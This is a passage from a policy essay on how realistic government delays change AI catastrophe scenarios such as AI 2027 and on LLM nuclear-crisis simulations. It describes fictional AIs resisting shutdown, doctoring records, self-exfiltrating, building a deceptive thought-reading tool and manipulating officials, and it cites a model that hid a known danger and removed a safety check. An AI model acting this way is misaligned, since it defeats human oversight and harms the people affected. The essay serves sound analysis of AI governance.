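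AI exercises for American officials began only recently. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes a four-hour game in June 2024 for more than 50 experts from government and industry. The organisers kept the simulated attack secret, as they normally do, which is reasonable for security but prevents outsiders from learning whether the players did well.

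### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Some organisers now use AI to play the other side. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, describes a game held on 21 July 2026. Members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played Washington, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Such an opponent is realistic only to the extent that its choices resemble a leader's.

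In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew about the replacement.

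At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war broke out three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

None of the models chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest choice was to return to their starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Opponents reduced their level of violence after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

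GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further in games with deadlines. Against other models, it lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. The median of its highest scores in each game on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175, which is nuclear posturing, to 900, which is beyond the threshold for threatening a strategic strike. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure caused the whole change.

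These results are very weak evidence of how presidents would act. The models had no cities to lose and no voters, families or memories of Hiroshima. Payne gave them personalities and, in some games, told them that their opportunity might never come again. Human leaders have behaved quite differently. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions over Cuba, and no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne raises the possibility, though, that leaders have never faced enough pressure to use one.

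The experiment is better evidence about AI advisers, which officials in *AI 2027* come to rely on. An adviser with the same tendencies might leave concessions off the list of options or treat a small nuclear strike as an ordinary next step. It might also become far more aggressive when someone mentioned a deadline. Officials in an AI crisis would mention deadlines constantly, because each side would fear that the other was about to gain a permanent lead.

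Payne's models made the decisions themselves, and a model asked for advice might answer more cautiously. A careful official could also ask the model for three possible concessions. Newer models have overtaken the three Payne tested, so anyone planning to use an AI adviser would need to run the test again.

### The companies' own rehearsals

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a disaster, including what governments might do to them, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said that it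 doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

The planners expect Washington to respond late but strongly. In October they thought regulation had no chance of passing for the time being. But they expected the Democrats to gain from the November elections, and assumed the party would move fast to shut AI down after a disaster.

The companies also expect an attempted shutdown to face problems. Congress might not understand the technology well enough, and a sudden stop could damage an economy that now depends heavily on building data centres. Dangerous open-weight models would remain on other people's computers regardless of the law. The companies have an obvious interest in believing that a shutdown would fail, but the problem with open-weight models is real, and European officials encountered it in their own exercise.

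A Democratic aide told Curi that Washington can put party differences aside in a real crisis, citing the 2008 financial crisis. That year the House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion bank rescue on 29 September and passed a revised version four days later. Congress could move so quickly partly because Treasury officials had already drafted an emergency plan in April.

The AI companies seem to have drawn the same lesson. Their plans focus on educating members of Congress now, so that they can influence the policies politicians turn to after the first catastrophe. If they succeed, the government's response could be fast and popular and still leave the companies with most of what they want.

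## What happens to the scenarios when governments behave more realistically

Even a fast and popular response to a dangerous AI can prevent a catastrophe only if it takes effect in time and deals with whatever made the AI dangerous. Adding the delays of real governments to the scenarios helps show which endings depend on how quickly governments act and which depend on the measures they choose.

### *AI 2027* with historical delays

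The window in *AI 2027* runs from September to December 2027, about 90 days counting from the middle of each month. It opens when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence against Agent-4, their best model. In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to protect its own interests, and OpenBrain starts using it internally in November.

Real cases supply a low and a high delay for each step:

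| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| The news reaches someone who can act | 3 days (AISI's runaway test agents, 2026) | 56 days (OpenAI's agents, 2026) |
| Leaders believe it and agree on the cause | 4 days (Ukraine blaming Russia for NotPetya, 2017) | 32 days (Britain after the WHO's declaration, 2020) |
| Leaders choose a measure | 1 day (the order against Anthropic, 2026) | 10 days (Britain's first lockdown, 2020) |
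| The measure takes effect | The same day (the order against Anthropic, 2026) | 21 days (General Motors' first ventilators, 2020) |

Each of the four steps has two possible delays, which gives 16 combinations with total delays of 8 to 119 days. Twelve combinations fit within 90 days. In the other four, reporting, the first step, is slow, and so are at least two of the later steps.

This is only an illustration, and 12 out of 16 doesn't mean a 75% chance of success, because the cases come from very different crises. A government that is slow at one step is probably slow at others, so very short and very long totals should be more common than the count suggests. An AI that framed somebody else could also make attribution much slower. American intelligence took almost five months to become confident about who was behind NotPetya, which is longer than the whole window.

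The length of the window matters more than any of these delays. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that AI might plausibly improve up to about five times faster or slower in 2027 than in their story, according to the copy of the text that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. At those speeds, the 90-day window would last between 18 and 450 days. The window may also be shorter in practice, because Agent-5 starts arranging the evidence that the committee sees as soon as it is in use. If people have to act before mid-November, they have about 60 days.

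| Window | What sets its length | Combinations that arrive in time |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | AI improves five times faster | 2 of 16 |
| 60 days | Agent-5 begins to control the evidence | 7 of 16 |
| 90 days | The scenario as written | 12 of 16 |
| 450 days | AI improves five times slower | 16 of 16 |

The reporting delay makes the most difference. Moving from its low figure to its high one adds 53 days, compared with 28 for belief and attribution, 21 for putting the measure into effect and 9 for choosing it, so how quickly the President decides hardly matters. With a 60-day window, slow reporting makes the response late under every combination of the other delays.

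### In time, but off target

Both endings of *AI 2027* pass the timing test, because the committee votes about a month after the first evidence. That is well inside the window and quite believable given the record. The race ending goes wrong because OpenBrain then changes the written rules its AI is supposed to follow and retrains it a little with a new technique, which removes the warning signs but leaves Agent-4's goals the same. A faster government that accepted the same fixes would have reached the same ending a few weeks earlier.

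The slowdown ending has a better response. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, and brings in several dozen outside researchers to join the ten or so it already has. They isolate frozen copies of the model from different weeks and ask each the same questions. Unable to coordinate their answers, the copies contradict one another, which convinces the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then builds a model that reasons in readable English. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but its makers can see what it is planning. By January 2028 the company has a successor with the right goals.

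That is about three months after the vote, and Kokotajlo no longer seems to believe that timeline. In the July 2026 podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce, he said that aligning an AI smarter than its makers would probably take more than a year, and that "most things take more than three months." One reason he gave is that a capable AI with the wrong goals may hide them, so developers can't simply test for the fault and repair it. They may also have to stop and start again each time the design changes on the way to superintelligence, and safety may simply take extra time. If he is right, a halt in October 2027 would arrive in time but would have to last far longer than it does in the story.

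Choosing the right measure can matter more than acting in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a government's response has a 75% chance of arriving in time and, if it does, a 20% chance of dealing with the cause. The overall chance of success is 15%. If the government always acted in time, that would rise to only 20%, while doubling the chance that the measure deals with the cause would raise it to 30%.

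### Changing one assumption at a time

**Other states act.** Another government's strongest move in *AI 2027* would probably be to cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips, but OpenBrain would keep the chips it already had. In the scenario, the world's AI computing power roughly doubles each year, so a 90-day embargo would leave the company with only about a sixth less than it would otherwise have had. A 450-day embargo would leave it with less than half of what it would otherwise have had. Foreign pressure therefore makes catastrophe less likely if takeoff is slow, but only changes how the story unfolds if takeoff is fast. A country that sheltered a fleeing AI would make matters worse at any takeoff speed.

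**The legislature and courts intervene.** A court could block the forced sale of computers in the slowdown ending if even one of the five companies sued. OpenBrain would then have about twice as much computing power as its Chinese rival instead of five times as much, which would increase the pressure to restart work before the new model was safe. But the ruling would also keep several companies independent, so the small group that gains enormous power in that ending would have less. A law passed a year earlier would do more good than either the sale or a ruling against it, especially if it gave officials the right to inspect models that a company uses only internally, so that they didn't have to wait for a whistleblower.

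**The first order is clumsy, and officials reverse it.** An order like the one against Anthropic, which lasted 18 days and never stopped the company's American staff from using the models, would let Agent-4 keep working on its successor. Officials might still have time to replace it. If every step went quickly, the first order would come on day 8. They could lift it on day 26, spend ten days choosing a better one and have that in force on day 36. If the news reached them slowly, the first order would come on day 61 and the second on day 89, with a day to spare. If they were also slow to believe the news, they would have no time for a second order.

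A clumsy order also warns the AI. If Agent-4 saw officials restrict its public release, it could guess that they might soon act against the copies inside the company, and prepare. Clumsy orders therefore make catastrophe more likely once a crisis is under way. A mistake made well before a crisis is more useful, because officials can learn which of their supposed powers they actually have.

**Agreements start narrow.** A working channel between the US and China for AI incidents would help somewhat in *AI 2027*. Chinese researchers have their own evidence of misalignment by November, and if American officials saw it earlier, they would have support for the memo from a source outside OpenBrain's internal quarrels. But in the race ending, the President turns down a pause because he thinks he is winning, and a better channel wouldn't change that.

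The same correction weakens *AI 2040* far more. In that scenario, a deal in 2029 prevents superintelligence from arriving in 2030. If the two countries moved only as fast as the superpowers did after the Cuban missile crisis, they would have a hotline within eight months but no limits on what either could build until late 2038, about eight years after superintelligence arrived. Even if everything in the plan happens on time, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

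The plan is easier to fix if the United States slows its own companies before there is a treaty. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that companies might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. That would leave more time from the start, so reporting and diplomacy would be less urgent. The plan would also no longer depend on a president agreeing to everything at once.

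One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan also misjudged American politics. He argued that if the government believes superintelligence is near and dangerous, it won't leave the technology in private hands, and if it doesn't believe this, it has no reason to make a deal with China. He pointed out that attacking unpopular AI companies would be an easy way to win votes. But the state can control a dangerous industry without owning it. Private companies, for example, run most American nuclear power stations under strict regulation. His point is more convincing as a warning about election campaigns, in which a simple promise may win more votes than a better policy.

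**Nobody is sure who attacked.** If governments took longer to work out who attacked them, the war in Joshua Clymer's story would be less likely, but the AI would still be free and could release its engineered organisms without a war. The delay would change the ending only if someone discovered the real culprit in that time.

### A published variant with a more capable government

*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog, revises *AI 2027* so that the US government reacts "somewhat more competently". This change is minor compared with two others. OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. Alignment is also slightly easier than in the original, and AI is better at manipulating people. The dates are the same as in the original.

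The government's first shock comes early, in May or June 2027. A hospital network asks NeuroMorph's model to update software that dispenses medicines. To make the software faster, the model removes a rarely needed safety check, and four patients die of overdoses. The model's records show that it had identified the danger but not reported it. NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress then requires companies to submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing, and approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

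When the memo about Agent-4 leaks on 10 October, the President can therefore refer the problem to the department. He has Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, test each other under its supervision. The results are unclear because Agent-4 has doctored its own records, but officials conclude that it is probably misaligned and that further training wouldn't fix it. By the end of October, the President orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down.

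That is about as well as anyone could expect a government to do. Officials act within three weeks of the leak, on a probability instead of proof, and they target the right system. But the order comes too late. Agent-4 expected trouble, and in early October it let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. It then made an ally of China's leading AI and spread more copies around the world. The researchers had circulated their memo only at the end of September, so there were only days to stop Agent-4 inside OpenBrain, not three months.

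In November Agent-4 offers its services to dozens of governments. The United States threatens to punish any country that accepts. It also offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that let inspectors look for Agent-4, and gives close allies votes on the most important decisions. The allies agree, but more than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse and start using Agent-4. On 4 December Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there, so the hostile AIs do not get the wider war they had hoped for.

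The three AIs then make a bargain that leaves humanity alive with a quarter of the universe. To enforce the accompanying treaty, governments switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing power for the first months of 2028. This outcome is much better than extinction, but still a permanent loss. Competent officials are only part of the reason for the improvement. Elara-3 also has the right goals, advises the White House to negotiate, and has most of America's computers behind it. The variant's author, who gives his name as Steven, says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team.

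He also attributes the better government response to competition between companies. To win customers and investors, they release powerful models sooner, and the public sees what those models can do. The hospital deaths and job losses then prepare politicians to act on the memo. These officials do better than those in *AI 2027* because they have had a warning, not because they are wiser. This fits the historical pattern in which governments respond strongly after visible harm, and it suggests that a secretive leading company is more dangerous than a careless one that sells flawed models to the public.

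One reader thought even this was too hopeful. He guessed that an AI would have to kill around 10,000 people by accident before the public cared enough, and that the result would probably be bad policy. The swine flu programme of 1976 followed a single death, but only because people remembered the 1918 pandemic, and they have no comparable AI disaster to remember. Four deaths in a hospital might well lead only to lawsuits.

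Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in his team's exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that there might have been a world war. He also admitted a flaw in his slowdown ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". If that is a mistake, the original three-month window is too long, and a government that waits for good evidence before it restricts a model may act after the window has closed.

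### Scenarios that barely change

More realistic governments make almost no difference to a scenario in which the AI gives no warning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, officials have nothing to report, attribute or decide. A government can still prevent such an ending if it acts without waiting for evidence of misbehaviour, for example by limiting the computing power used to train a model. The agents that broke into real systems in 2026 left plenty of traces, but they weren't trying very hard to hide, so they are weak evidence of what an AI that did try would leave behind.

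A very fast takeoff has much the same effect. If the window is 18 days, a government that spends 32 days in disbelief will be more than two weeks late, even if it does everything else quickly. Disagreement about takeoff speed therefore matters more than any disagreement about politicians. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* argues, against researchers who expect AI to spread slowly, that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and soon outgrow the obstacles they point to. Anyone who accepts this has reason to doubt any plan that starts with an emergency meeting, though a slower takeoff would probably give governments time to make several mistakes.

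*Gradual Disempowerment* also hardly changes, but for the opposite reason. Governments may have decades to act, which would be enough for even the slowest one in the table, but no crisis prompts them to.

### Could the AI manipulate the response?

All these calculations assume that officials are free to respond as earlier governments did. A superhuman AI might prevent this. It could make officials slower to believe warnings by discrediting the people who give them, or steer a frightened government towards a useless measure. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds a tool that is supposed to read an AI's thoughts. The tool gives correct answers in every test but always reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

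Kokotajlo and colleagues say in an appendix that they aren't sure even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, but they think their story would work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 tells leaders what they already want to believe, gives them excellent advice on other subjects, and benefits from their having plenty of other worries. Governments have often believed reassuring experts without any help from AI, so this part of the scenario is hard to dismiss.

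In the best-known reply, *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that defenders would gain better tools as well. To show how a biological attack could fail, he estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, instant testing and isolation by three, and a simple boost to the immune system by one and a half, which together make a factor of 18. A person with measles infects perhaps 15 others in a population without immunity, so a cut of that size would bring the number below one and the outbreak would die out. But his overall range is a factor of 10 to 20, and at the lower end measles would still spread.

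Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If everyone has an AI that finds software flaws, developers can fix the flaws before they release a program. People could also have an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them, to check what a more powerful AI tells them. Giving one to everybody would take years, but Buterin thinks equipping politicians, civil servants and some company staff would be enough at first. Defence wouldn't have to be perfect either, because an AI that already holds a strong position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

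Buterin says his arguments hold only if the leading AI does not control local police and other physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not dominate the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He also says that his arguments get stronger the later superhuman AI arrives.

Kokotajlo (2025) pointed out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that those conditions fail in the race ending. Nobody there has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the protective devices would come from the same misaligned systems that plan the attack. Those systems could visibly fund defensive projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would work. Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought people might detect this. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good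 idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign.

Kokotajlo doubted that such a gap would convince enough people. He said outsiders could already list reforms that OpenAI should make to prevent a concentration of power, and when the company ignored most of them, people would not generally agree that it was plotting something. Lukas Finnveden replied that it depends on who is asking. A few worried employees would not succeed, but a whole company that distrusted its AI could insist. Kokotajlo agreed, and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI. He also conceded that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in his story.

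They also disagreed about how far behind the defenders could safely be. Kokotajlo feared that an AI with the right goals would lose to a hostile one that was six months ahead. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expected that making an AI safe would delay a company by more than that. Davidson thought a six-month gap would be fine, since it would take years to build the factories and robots needed for a takeover.

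Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defence tends to keep up with attack, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged. The question is fair, and it fits the pandemic record, in which governments rehearsed for disasters and then left most of the weaknesses in place. Buterin shows that a better defence is possible, but not that anyone will install it before it is needed.

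His most useful idea for the government's response is the second adviser. The variant with competing AIs works roughly this way, since Elara-3 detects Agent-4's deception when human scientists can't. An official who consults several AIs from unrelated developers is harder to fool than one who relies on the leading company's model, and this is easy to arrange in advance. But Abram Demski warned in the same discussion that even hundreds of developers might train their models with similar methods on similar data. Their AIs could then share faults, so several advisers might agree and all be wrong.
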